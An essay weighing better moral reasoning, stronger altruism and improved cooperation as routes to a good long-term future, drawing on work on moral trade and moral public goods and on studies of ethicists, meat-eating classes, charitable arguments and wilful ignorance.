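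The $50 billion figure is a rough estimate. People with more than $30 million in assets gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth. If they give in proportion to their wealth, their share is a little under $50 billion. Forethought also notes that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, so gifts may make up 20 to 50% of what they spend, which would put their total spending at $100 billion to $250 billion a year. The 6% figure leaves out any reinvested money that later goes to charity, for example through a will.

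The figures show that an income of tens of millions a year doesn't usually make people give most of it away. They are much weaker evidence about people a million times richer. Billionaires are also an unusual group, because people who enjoy accumulating money are more likely to become billionaires and to go on accumulating it. The evidence against relying on wealth to produce altruism is therefore not very strong. But even if wealth did make people generous, they would still have to work out what to give to, and a trillionaire could get this wrong by spending everything on monuments to a god who does not exist.

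### Replies from readers

In the discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's post, the commenter OscarD suggested that prosperity might work in another way, since people who are richer, happier and wiser may have more time and emotional capacity to think about ethics. OscarD also suggested that ending the worst abuse of children might keep some of them from becoming the worst adults. Moorhouse partly agreed, but replied that thinking about ethics would still compete with other ways of spending free time, as it does for the very rich today. He added that progress that makes it cheaper to help others usually also makes it cheaper for them to help themselves, except when those others are animals.

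OscarD also doubted that most people have to care about the good de dicto, because a minority who did could gradually influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse answered that this works only if better moral views are also more persuasive, and worried that some bad ideas may spread more easily. OscarD replied that even if persuasiveness were unrelated to truth, true views would have a slight advantage because some people would promote them for being true. This seems right, provided the minority can recognise those views. The minority would then need both good reasoning and a de dicto motive, while the majority could follow custom.

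An example from the same discussion shows why it is risky to rely on a wise ruler. Suppose one person in a hundred has the right values, and the value achieved rises with the square root of the share of power these people hold. If one randomly chosen person rules, there is a 1% chance of achieving the maximum, so the expected value is 0.01 of the maximum. If power is spread evenly, the 1% with the right values achieve √0.01, or 0.1, which is ten times as much. The square-root formula is made up for illustration, but OscarD and MacAskill agreed that a small share of power held by people with the right values can achieve a lot, because people with different values can trade. MacAskill thinks partial agreement combined with such trade is the most likely way to reach a nearly ideal future. Even so, he puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only about 5 to 10% of what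 it could be.

A low percentage need not mean a bad future. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a later exchange with readers, Moorhouse points out that a world with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value might still be wildly better than ours. One reader compared society to a ship and asked why people should steer for a distant island they will probably miss, when they could improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better waters. This is a sensible framing for someone choosing what to fund now. Better judgement and a stronger wish to do good would both make society more likely to improve, even if people never agree on what the best future is.

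## The case for improving cooperation instead

OscarD and MacAskill agreed that a small minority with the right values could achieve a lot by trading with everyone else. Some writers go further and suggest that people don't have to become much wiser or more altruistic, as long as they can make agreements and keep them. People with different moral views could trade, and people who all care slightly about the same thing could bind one another to pay for it. On this view, effort should go into contracts, taxes, voting systems and courts instead of philosophy or kindness.

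### Trading across moral disagreements

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. Ord imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who gives little to the poor, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor but thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and he will stop eating meat. Both think the deal makes the world better, even though neither has changed the other's moral views.

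Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. They could both give the money to Oxfam instead. Both can prefer this even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca would then think Christopher's donation cancels half of hers, so the two together are worth as much to her as $500 for her own side. She should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if she thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in her campaign.

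Such trades are rare, which Ord attributes to a lack of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. They could each deposit money that they would lose by cheating, but no contract can establish what Paul would have eaten without the deal. Legal problems can also prevent trades. In 2012 a website called Repledge offered to match donations to the Democrats against donations to the Republicans and send both to charity, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law.

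### Dividing the galaxies

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that WAM-convergence will happen and place more hope in trades on a far larger scale. In Forethought's main example, most people have common-sense moral views and a small group are utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could take all the other galaxies within reach. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggests that each group might get 99.99% of what it would want if it controlled everything.

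The deal works because the majority cares mostly about what is nearby and the utilitarians don't mind where happiness occurs. Groups could also trade if one were more patient than the other, or more willing to take risks. Sometimes the same resources could serve both groups. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might build one society that is both very blissful and very wise.

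Bargaining can also be better than fighting. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who would remove most wild habitats to prevent suffering. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting is worth 50 to each. Suppose they agree instead to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Each side might value that outcome at 60.

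Such bargains reflect each side's power rather than the merit of its arguments. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. In Tomasik's example, the bargain then gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both gain, but the weaker side still gets much less.

Moorhouse and MacAskill set three conditions for reaching a mostly-great future through cooperation. Some people, possibly as few as one in a million when weighted by power, must hold the right moral view. They must want to spend most of their resources acting on it, and they must be able to bargain with everyone else. If a handful of people held all the power, probably none of them would have the right view. A majority could also ban whatever the minority valued most. So this approach still requires wisdom and altruism, but from far fewer people.

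Trade achieves much less between groups whose wants have no limit. Two kinds of utilitarian who disagree about which experiences are best will both want every galaxy. They can gain by sharing only if both views rate some kind of life more than half as good as the best one, and even a life nearly perfect on both views would only double the value each gets. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a thousand has the right altruistic values, such people will make up about one in a hundred of those with unlimited wants. Without a useful compromise, people with the right values might end up with only about 1% of the distant galaxies.

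### Threats

Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her money. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world would be better if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, by contrast, both parties are glad to have met.

Offering to pay factory farmers to close down could have the same result, because someone might plan the worst farm imaginable and ask for money not to open it. The buyer would have the same problem as Victoria, since nobody could be sure whether the farm would have opened anyway. MacAskill calls extortion "my biggest worry" about a world of widely shared power and trade. Ord is less worried about a milder case, in which someone starts eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. He says people would stop offering to pay if they believed the offers did more harm than good. This is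 a fair answer about offers, but a blackmailer can make threats even when nobody has offered to pay.

Carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the gains from trade. Suppose 99% of resources produce one unit of good per unit of resources, and the other 1% go to carrying out threats that do 100 units of harm per unit. The average is then 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. The figure of 100 is invented, but suffering counts for more than happiness on many moral views, and it may also take fewer resources to produce. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with good values could lose most of what they had, because they would give resources to blackmailers and would probably be less willing to blackmail others.

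Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats closely and that little has been written publicly about them, partly because discussing threats may encourage them. They are also unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. The problem of threats seems to me the most serious weakness in the case for moral trade, because the people who care most about others' suffering are the most exposed to blackmail.

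### A dollar each

Suppose a million people each value a dollar spent on some shared cause, such as ending factory farming, at a thousandth of a dollar spent on themselves. Anyone who gives alone gives up a dollar for something they value at a tenth of a cent, so nobody gives. But if a law makes all of them give a dollar, the cause receives $1 million, which each of them values at $1,000. The law has to be binding, because anyone who escaped it would keep their dollar and still get almost the full $1,000 of value. The same reasoning explains how a Californian could buy caged eggs and also vote to ban them.

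In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor call such causes *moral public goods*, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. They trace the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty "provided everyone else did". They think the idea could matter enormously in a future where people decide what to do with galaxies they will never visit.

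Their model has 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's utility is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*g*

where *x* is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is what they spend on things that only they value, such as simulations of themselves, and *g* is what everyone together spends on a good that all of them value.

| Who decides | Basics | Things only the buyer values | Shared good |
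|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The next dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√*x*) to a person's utility, which falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches $400. A dollar spent on *y*, the things only that person values, also adds 0.025, so people acting alone spend $400 on basics and the rest on *y*. When all 10 billion people coordinate, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, which adds 0.05 to that person's utility. That is twice what a dollar spent on *y* adds, so each person spends $100 on basics and everything else on the shared good.

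The best argument for working on cooperation instead of motivation is that coordination gets 99% of the world's wealth spent on the shared good without making anyone more altruistic. A lone ruler would have to care more than five billion times as much about the shared good before spending anything on it.

But the result depends on the number of people who coordinate multiplied by how much each of them cares. If only four billion people coordinated, a dollar would add 0.02, and they would spend nothing on the shared good. If they then cared 30% more about it, a dollar would add 0.026, and they would switch all their spending from *y* to the shared good. So a small increase in altruism can still make a huge difference when a group is slightly too small to fund the good without it.

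### Getting people to pay

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor conclude that power should be widely shared and that governments should be able to tax people to fund shared goods that voters choose. They oppose splitting the world into millions of independent states that nobody can compel to contribute. Social pressure can also get people to pay, but it probably works best in communities of at most a few thousand.

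Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor had hoped that voluntary contracts would work, but now doubt it. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if one person refuses, perhaps by mistake. If only 90% of people need to sign, each person may hold out in the hope that enough others will sign. In one example, 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent, and each can promise a dollar on condition that at least 900 people sign. If the contract took effect, each signer would get $9 worth of the good for $1, but the chance of that is only about one in three. Advanced technology might also let people alter their minds so that they no longer cared about the good and had no reason to sign. Contracts that run over several rounds might do better, but the three have spent less time on those.

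They also discuss a stranger way to avoid the problem, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If the universe contains vast numbers of people who make decisions much as you do, your choice to fund a shared good is evidence that they will fund it too. Someone who treats this evidence as a reason to act has no incentive to free-ride, and even a dictator might help fund the good. But this requires people to accept a disputed theory of rational choice and to believe that distant strangers' decisions resemble their own.

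The model's conclusions also depend on what people want. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, and rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is more effective than they thought. Coordination makes each dollar do more good, but these people would not give more because of it.

Sharing power without coordination can even reduce giving. In the earlier invented example, people keep the first $1 million a year and give away the rest. One person with $1 billion gives away $999 million, while a thousand people with $1 million each give nothing. If the thousand agreed to all give the same amount, each dollar one of them gave would bring $1,000 to the cause. They would then keep only $1,000 each and give away $999 million between them, the same amount as the billionaire.

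### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor suggest that if coordination works, how much people care about their shared goals may matter less than what those goals are. This weakens the case for cooperation as a replacement for better moral reasoning. People who agree to tax themselves for a worthless cause will waste far more than they would have wasted separately. Coordination, like motivation, also makes people with bad aims more effective.

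People might, for example, cooperate to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or choose a cause that is too narrow. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a nationalist who values a dollar spent on himself 100 times as much as a dollar spent on the nation, and 10,000 times as much as a dollar spent on a good that all humanity values. Coordinating with a billion fellow nationalists multiplies the value of his dollar by 10 million, while coordinating with all 10 billion people multiplies it by only 1 million, so he will choose the nation.

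Ord thinks moral trade is unlikely to make things worse overall, because people's moral views probably cluster around the truth. If they systematically tended away from it, he says, moral education and strength of will would make things worse too. That seems right about morality as a whole, but it is less reassuring about particular blind spots, since most people could be right about murder, honesty and poverty and still agree on a food policy that is terrible for hens.

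Hens and people who do not yet exist cannot take part in the bargain, and companies might design digital minds that never complain or even enjoy their servitude. Such beings are protected only if somebody with bargaining power cares about them, as Victoria cares about the animals Paul would have eaten. A few such people may be enough when the protection costs little. MacAskill thinks that with better ways of making deals, people who care about animals could probably pay to end factory farming, because meat-eaters don't want the suffering for its own sake, though they perhaps could not end all animal farming. But people won't offer to pay to end a wrong that nobody has noticed, as in Williams's unknown catastrophes.

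Defenders of cooperation can reply that good institutions also improve people's values over time. Ord cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if they start for the wrong reasons, so Paul might become more compassionate after a few years without meat. Tomasik adds that open debate can benefit people on all sides of a compromise, since many people are glad to change their minds in response to good evidence and arguments. MacAskill thinks people reflect better when they have to deal with equals, and that a supreme ruler would lose the criticism that improves ideas. He admires the American Constitutional Convention for agreeing on procedures that left later generations room to experiment.

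These are good reasons to expect institutions to change people's values, but weaker reasons to expect those values to improve. If people become just by doing just things, they may also become cruel by doing cruel things, so institutions that reward harsh punishment could make people harsher.

### Who builds the institutions?

A system that makes everyone contribute is itself a public good, so each person would rather someone else set it up. Powerful people may also have strong reasons to prevent it. In the model above, an ordinary person's utility rises from 260 to 505 when everyone coordinates. A ruler who owned everything would fall from a utility of 2.5 trillion to 505 by sharing power equally and joining the agreement. Getting the ruler to agree would take good will, or enough opposition to make refusing dangerous, because no contract could make that loss attractive to a selfish ruler.

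Self-interest can give people more reason to cooperate when no one has won yet. Somebody who mainly wants to live forever in comfort gains little from owning a second galaxy, so she should prefer a guaranteed small share to a gamble on getting everything. Tomasik also points out that when the same parties meet repeatedly, they can learn to cooperate without an institution to enforce it, because each can punish cheating in the next round. But some people might prefer the gamble. If someone values resources by the square of their amount, half of everything is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so a 50% chance of getting everything is twice as good as a guaranteed half.

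A promise to share is also worth little once one side is strong enough to break it safely, so the means of enforcing it must exist beforehand. Agreements to slow AI development face the same difficulty. And agreements cannot restrain the one person in a million whom Persson and Savulescu fear, who wants to do harm and has no interest in a bargain.

Designing the institutions takes moral judgement as well as good will. Someone has to decide who can take part, what a majority may forbid, and how to tell a threat from a hard bargain. Suppose a landowner says he will cut down a forest unless conservationists pay him. He is making a threat if he has no right to cut it down, or would do so only to get their money. If he has that right and would otherwise sell the timber, he is bargaining. A court cannot tell the two cases apart without some view about what people are entitled to do. The designers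 of such a court would have to answer some difficult moral questions well, even though they would not need to make everyone else wise.

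## Whether better reasoning changes what people do

Even if the designers of such a court found the right answers, the answers would do no good unless somebody acted on them. The reasoning-first view therefore depends on good arguments changing conduct at least some of the time. On the motivation-first view, people who reason better will mostly carry on as before, and may get better at making excuses. If reasoning and motivation depend on each other, arguments should move people who already care, mainly when acting demands little of them. If failed cooperation is the real problem, arguments should change how people vote more than what they buy.

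The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have tested some of these predictions on their own profession. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, describe four simple views of what philosophical reflection does:

- On the *booster view*, reflection uncovers moral truths, and people who find them behave somewhat better.
- On the *motivationally ineffectual discovery view*, reflection uncovers moral truths, but people go on behaving as they did.
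- On the *rationalisation view*, reflective people adjust their principles to suit what they were going to do anyway. In the worst case, this frees them to do things they would otherwise have resisted.
- On the *epiphenomenalist view*, reflection changes neither attitudes nor conduct.

The reasoning-first view depends on something like the booster view. A defender of the motivation-first view could accept either the discovery view or the rationalisation view.

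### Do ethics professors behave better?

If moral reflection improves conduct, ethicists should behave better than their colleagues, assuming they did not start out worse. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, combine seventeen comparisons between ethicists and other philosophers. They looked at who voted, who talked during conference presentations, who left cups behind and who paid the registration fee. They also sent professors emails that seemed to come from students. Ethicists answered 62% of these emails, other philosophers 59%, and professors in other fields 58%.

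Altogether, ethicists did the wrong thing in 20.8% of 8,477 observations and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them. In one comparison, the ethicists came out worse. Of the relatively obscure philosophy books that were off the shelf at leading academic libraries, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of the others. (The library records do not show who had them, so the culprits may not have been ethicists.)

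Most of these comparisons are a poor test of the reasoning-first view. People already know they should return library books, so a philosopher's training adds nothing except perhaps a stronger wish to do it. Eating meat is a better test because ethicists have distinctive opinions about it. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
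|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating mammals is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say they eat mammals at no meals in a week | 27% | 20% | 14% |

Ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely than professors in other fields to condemn eating mammals, but only 8 points less likely to have eaten one at their last evening meal, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. This is what the discovery view predicts. The figures for people who never eat mammals give the booster view more support, though one favourable result among so many comparisons is weak evidence.

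The results on charity conflict. Two-thirds of ethicists said they had given at least 3% of their income, compared with 42% of other philosophers and 63% of other professors. But when Schwitzgebel and Rust promised half of the people they surveyed a $10 donation to charity for each completed questionnaire, the ethicists' response rate stayed at 59%, while the other philosophers' rate rose from 59% to 67%.

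Both the booster view and the rationalisation view predict that ethicists' conduct will match their opinions unusually well, because they change either their conduct or their opinions. But the correlation between opinion and conduct across the issues in the survey did not differ significantly among the three groups. It was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors.

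Later surveys by other researchers mostly had similar results. In a survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved no better, except on vegetarianism, where they had stricter views and also reported better conduct. A Chinese survey also found few differences, but only 368 of 4,482 professors replied.

Moral reflection may still change what people do. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested that ethicists may have changed their habits as undergraduates. Or ethicists may aim to be about as good as the people around them. If most people aim at that, an argument will do little if it convinces only one professor, but could change what everyone in the department does if it convinces them all.

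### Teaching students about meat

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving an argument to some people and not to others. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed the direct evidence on ethics teaching and found two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of donations to student charities. They suggested no overall effect, but four studies were too few to support a firm conclusion.

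Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) then ran a much better test at the University of California, Riverside, reported in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* They divided 1,332 students in four philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article by James Rachels against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for fifty minutes and could watch a film about factory farming. The other group did the same with material on charitable giving. Cokelet and Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* is probably the best-known argument for vegetarianism, expected the first group to buy substantially less meat. Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

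Schwitzgebel was wrong. The researchers obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a cheeseburger, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. The decline lasted at least several weeks and came from many students buying slightly less meat. Only one student appeared to have become vegetarian.

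Opinions shifted more than purchases. After the class, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. But a student's opinion was a poor guide to what that student bought. The correlation was only −0.13, so differences of opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in meat buying. (Some of this weakness is probably noise, because many students made only a few purchases.)

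Another part of the study found no difference between the groups. The researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and 10% of the vouchers used in each group went on a meatless meal. Only 373 students used theirs, so the study could have missed a real difference of up to about six percentage points. It also found a hint that moral arguments can backfire. Students who had read Singer's case against spending money on luxuries were less likely to say they would avoid such spending than students who had read about meat.

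All the assistants who taught the meat classes in the earlier experiment were vegetarians, so the students may have been copying or pleasing their teachers. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students and mostly meat-eating assistants, and showed the film to only half of the discussion groups. They had purchase records for 113 of these students and compared them with 226 students who had not taken the classes. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases among those who took the classes and stayed at about 30% among those who did not. The decline was similar whether or not the assistant was a vegetarian.

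The film makes the result harder to interpret. Meat fell from 30% to 21% of purchases among students who saw it and from 30% to 25% among those who did not. The smaller decline only just reached statistical significance, and it was not detectable among purchases of at least $4.99. Yet students who only read and discussed the article changed their opinions as much as those who also saw the film, and were at least as willing to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. I think argument alone probably reduces meat buying a little, but the purchase records do not firmly establish this.

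The follow-up also shows how far people can fall short of their intentions. Some students said after the class that they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month. Meat still appeared in 32% of their larger purchases, compared with 47% for everyone else.

How long such changes last is uncertain. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante gave economics students at Occidental College a talk on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues' summary of the first results, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the students' meals, then slowly returned to its old level within the academic year. But in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023), Jalil and colleagues report a drop of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal. The talk appealed to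 the students' own health as well as to ethics, so moral argument may not account for the whole effect.

### Arguments that raise donations

Giving away money is a more direct sacrifice than buying a cheese quesadilla instead of a burger, and early attempts to argue people into donating went badly. Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, compared philosophical arguments with a story about a child whose life had improved because of donations. They had repeatedly failed to write an argument that raised donations, so Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered a $1,000 prize to anyone who could. Entries could not tell stories, describe anything vividly or mention real people.

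The contest received ninety entries. In the winning entry, Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer said that $25 can save a child in a developing country from going blind, and asked readers what they would give to save their own child's sight. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports two experiments with the entries. In one of them, 2,161 people read either one of five promising arguments or a neutral text. Those who read an argument gave about $1 more of a possible $10 bonus to charity than those who read the neutral text.

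In the other experiment, 8,982 people each read one of the ninety arguments. *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (2024), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog Splintered Mind, gives early results. People who read arguments that mentioned children promised $3.76 on average, compared with $3.26 for the other arguments. The average was $3.22 for arguments that appealed to the reader's self-interest and $3.49 for the rest. Each participant had a one in ten chance of receiving the bonus, so promising an extra dollar cost ten cents on average.

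Some early results did not hold up. Four arguments that appealed to equality seemed to do best, raising $3.99 on average, but the later analysis lists mentioning people's equal standing among the less useful approaches. With only four such arguments, one very successful entry could have produced the whole effect.

The experiments show that arguments can persuade people, but not that better reasoning leads to better conduct. The researchers chose the conclusion, so participants did not have to find it themselves. Answering objections is a large part of good philosophy, but arguments that did so raised slightly less money than the others. The most successful argument, which raised an average of $4.88, was that evolution has disposed people to ignore the suffering of distant strangers, much as Persson and Savulescu claim, but that they need not act that way. It included the claim that a five-dollar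 mosquito net can save a life. A single net can do that, but most do not, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life with nets costs thousands of dollars on average. The argument that raised the most money could therefore have badly misled people about how much good they were doing.

One commenter on the post reported that several of their students started giving to charity after reading Singer, but that the ones they followed up with had stopped once the semester ended.

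### Scores on moral reasoning tests

To measure how well people reason about morality, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg presented them with dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and graded their reasons instead of their answers. He gave low scores to people who mentioned only the risk of prison and high scores to those who appealed to principles that everyone could accept.

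Augusto Blasi's *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) reviewed 75 early studies of whether such scores predict conduct, and 57 of them found that people with higher scores behaved better. *The Moral Judgment of Juvenile Delinquents* (Stams and colleagues, 2006) combined 50 studies and found that young offenders scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower than others their age. The gap is large, but it does not show that poor reasoning causes crime. A violent home could damage both a child's reasoning and their conduct, and offenders may have learned to explain themselves in terms of punishment because they have experienced so much of it.

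Measures of motivation do not predict conduct especially well either. *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) combined 111 studies of *moral identity*, or how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. Moral identity had a correlation of 0.22 with moral behaviour, accounting for about 5% of the variation. These studies measured different people and different behaviour from those of Stams and colleagues, so we cannot rank the two factors by comparing the figures. But a defender of the motivation-first view cannot dismiss moral reasoning for predicting conduct imperfectly, since moral identity does too.

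### Choosing not to know

So far, people have received the moral information whether they wanted it or not, but outside a classroom they often have to look for it. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested whether people would look for it. In the basic version of their experiment, each player could choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. Of 19 players, 74% chose the equal split.

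In another version, players knew that they would get $6 or $5, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, taking the $6 would also be better for the stranger. Players could find out for free by clicking a button. Of 32 players, 44% did not click. Among the 16 whose payments were the same as in the basic version, only 38% chose the equal split.

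These numbers are very small, but the main result has held up. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments like this. About 40% of people avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it automatically.

Better reasoning would not have helped these people much, because they only had to click a button to find out whether their choice hurt the stranger. A completely selfish player would take the $6 whatever the stranger got, but many of the players who avoided the information would apparently have given up the extra dollar if they had known that it hurt someone. They seem to care about being fair, or at least about seeing themselves as fair, but not enough to find out whether they are, so they lack a strong de dicto motive. This supports Dai's suspicion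 that few people search hard for flaws in their own good intentions, though some players may also skip the button out of haste or laziness.

People can behave better without a change of character, though. Showing people the consequences made them more generous, and a law could show them to shoppers by requiring egg cartons to carry a photograph of the hens' cage.

### Clever partisans

People who look at the evidence may still read it in a self-serving way, and being clever might make this worse. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results from an invented study. In one version, the study tested a skin cream. Among patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. So 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 84%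 of those who did not, but a hasty reader sees that 223 is the largest number and concludes that the cream works.

People who were good with numbers did better on this problem. In another version, the figures were similar but concerned whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime, and people were more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics. The difference was 25 percentage points among people who were poor with numbers and 45 among those who were good with them. Kahan and colleagues suggested that numerate people check the arithmetic only when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

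If that is right, better reasoning could make political disagreement worse, but the replications are mixed. In *I'll See It When I Believe It* (2020), Nurse and Grant found a similar pattern among Australian voters given figures about climate policy. *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy* (2021), by Emil Persson and colleagues, did not find good evidence that partisan bias grows steadily with numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample.

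It is therefore doubtful that cleverness makes partisanship worse, but this doesn't show that cleverness cures it. Emil Persson and colleagues still found that people favoured answers that suited their politics, often to much the same extent whether or not they were good with numbers. Some of this may be reasonable. Someone with good evidence that gun bans work has reason to double-check a table suggesting the opposite, though a fair-minded person would also check the tables that agree with them.

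### Arguments, skill and curiosity

People who disagree about whether better reasoning improves conduct often mean different things by "better reasoning". It can mean knowing more moral arguments, being better at judging arguments, or having a stronger wish to find out whether one is wrong. An ethics professor certainly knows more arguments, but may or may not be better in the other two ways. The students at Riverside learned one new argument in under a week, which can hardly have made them better reasoners in general. Kohlberg's tests come closer to measuring skill, but someone could score well by learning how principled people talk. The players who did not click the button already understood the game but lacked curiosity.

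The reasoning-first view is mainly about skill with unsettled questions, which none of these experiments tested. A more relevant study would train people to evaluate arguments without telling them what to conclude, then check years later whether their conduct had changed. Researchers would still need a way to tell whether the change was for the better. The Riverside researchers partly avoided this difficulty by choosing meat eating as their subject, since most philosophers who write about it agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat. Philosophers have not reached similar agreement about population ethics.

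The three also affect one another. People who want to know whether they are wrong will look for new arguments and practise judging them, while clever people who do not want to know can use each new argument as another excuse. This suggests that the wish to find out may be the best of the three to strengthen first, at least in people whose judgement is already fair.

### From lunches to laws

A seven-point drop in meat purchases is modest, and a government deciding whether to ban cages is in a very different position from a student in a canteen. A student who changes their mind can easily act on it at the next meal. An egg company that gives up cages may lose customers to competitors that keep them, and a manager who argues for the change may lose their job. If arguments have only a small effect on what students buy, they might have even less effect where acting is harder.

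But opinions can matter more in politics than in a shop. In the first Riverside study, the gap in opinion between the two groups was fourteen points, twice the fall in meat purchases. The same shift among voters would turn a 45% minority in favour of a ban into a 59% majority, and the ban would then bind people whose shopping habits had not changed. California's vote on caged eggs shows that people will vote for standards they don't follow when they shop. However, the students had only just discussed the subject, and voters in a real campaign would also hear from the egg industry.

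Organisations can avoid knowledge more systematically than individuals, but they can also make it harder to avoid. Suppose each of five directors has a 40% chance of preferring not to know how badly the company's hens are injured, and any one of them can demand a report that all must read. If their preferences are independent, the chance that nobody asks is about 1% (0.4^5). If only the chair can put the subject on the agenda, that chance rises to 40%. The directors are equally curious in both cases, so here the rules matter more than anyone's reasoning or character.

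Studies that measure average effects may also miss the people whose changes matter most. The primatologist Jane Goodall and Ingrid Newkirk, who co-founded the campaigning group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, both say they became vegetarians after reading *Animal Liberation*. Such stories are weak evidence, since people do not always know what changed their minds. But if one reader in a hundred thousand starts an organisation that changes the law, an experiment with a few hundred students will almost certainly not include such a reader.

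## What drove past moral change

The largest moral changes take generations, far longer than any experiment on students lasts. In 1770 slavery was legal throughout Europe's American colonies, and today it is illegal in every country. Abolition is the best example the reasoning-first view could have if better arguments brought it about, but it supports different priorities if the cause was revolts, profits or political luck.

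### Owners who knew

Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature because they cannot deliberate for themselves, and that they benefit from having a master do it for them. If he was sincere, he needed a better argument or better evidence about the people he was describing, because a stronger sense of duty would only have made him defend slavery more firmly. But his case also shows that general reasoning ability doesn't guarantee sound moral conclusions. He more or less founded logic, and he knew that some of his contemporaries thought slavery rested only on force and convention.

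Patrick Henry, the Virginian remembered for demanding liberty or death, believed slavery was wrong but owned slaves anyway. In *Patrick Henry to Robert Pleasants*, a letter of January 1773, he thanks a Quaker acquaintance for a book against the slave trade and calls slavery an "Abominable Practice". He then admits that he owns slaves he bought himself, citing the "general inconvenience of living without them", and adds, "I will not, I cannot justify it." According to Milestone Documents' *Patrick Henry*, he recognised that he was unwilling to make the financial sacrifice. Another book would have told him nothing new, and to act on what he already believed he needed to care more or have less to lose.

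The letter may make him look better than he was, since he had reason to sound ashamed when writing to a Quaker and could do so without giving anything up. The inconvenience was also partly a cooperation problem, because a planter who freed his slaves had to compete with neighbours who kept theirs.

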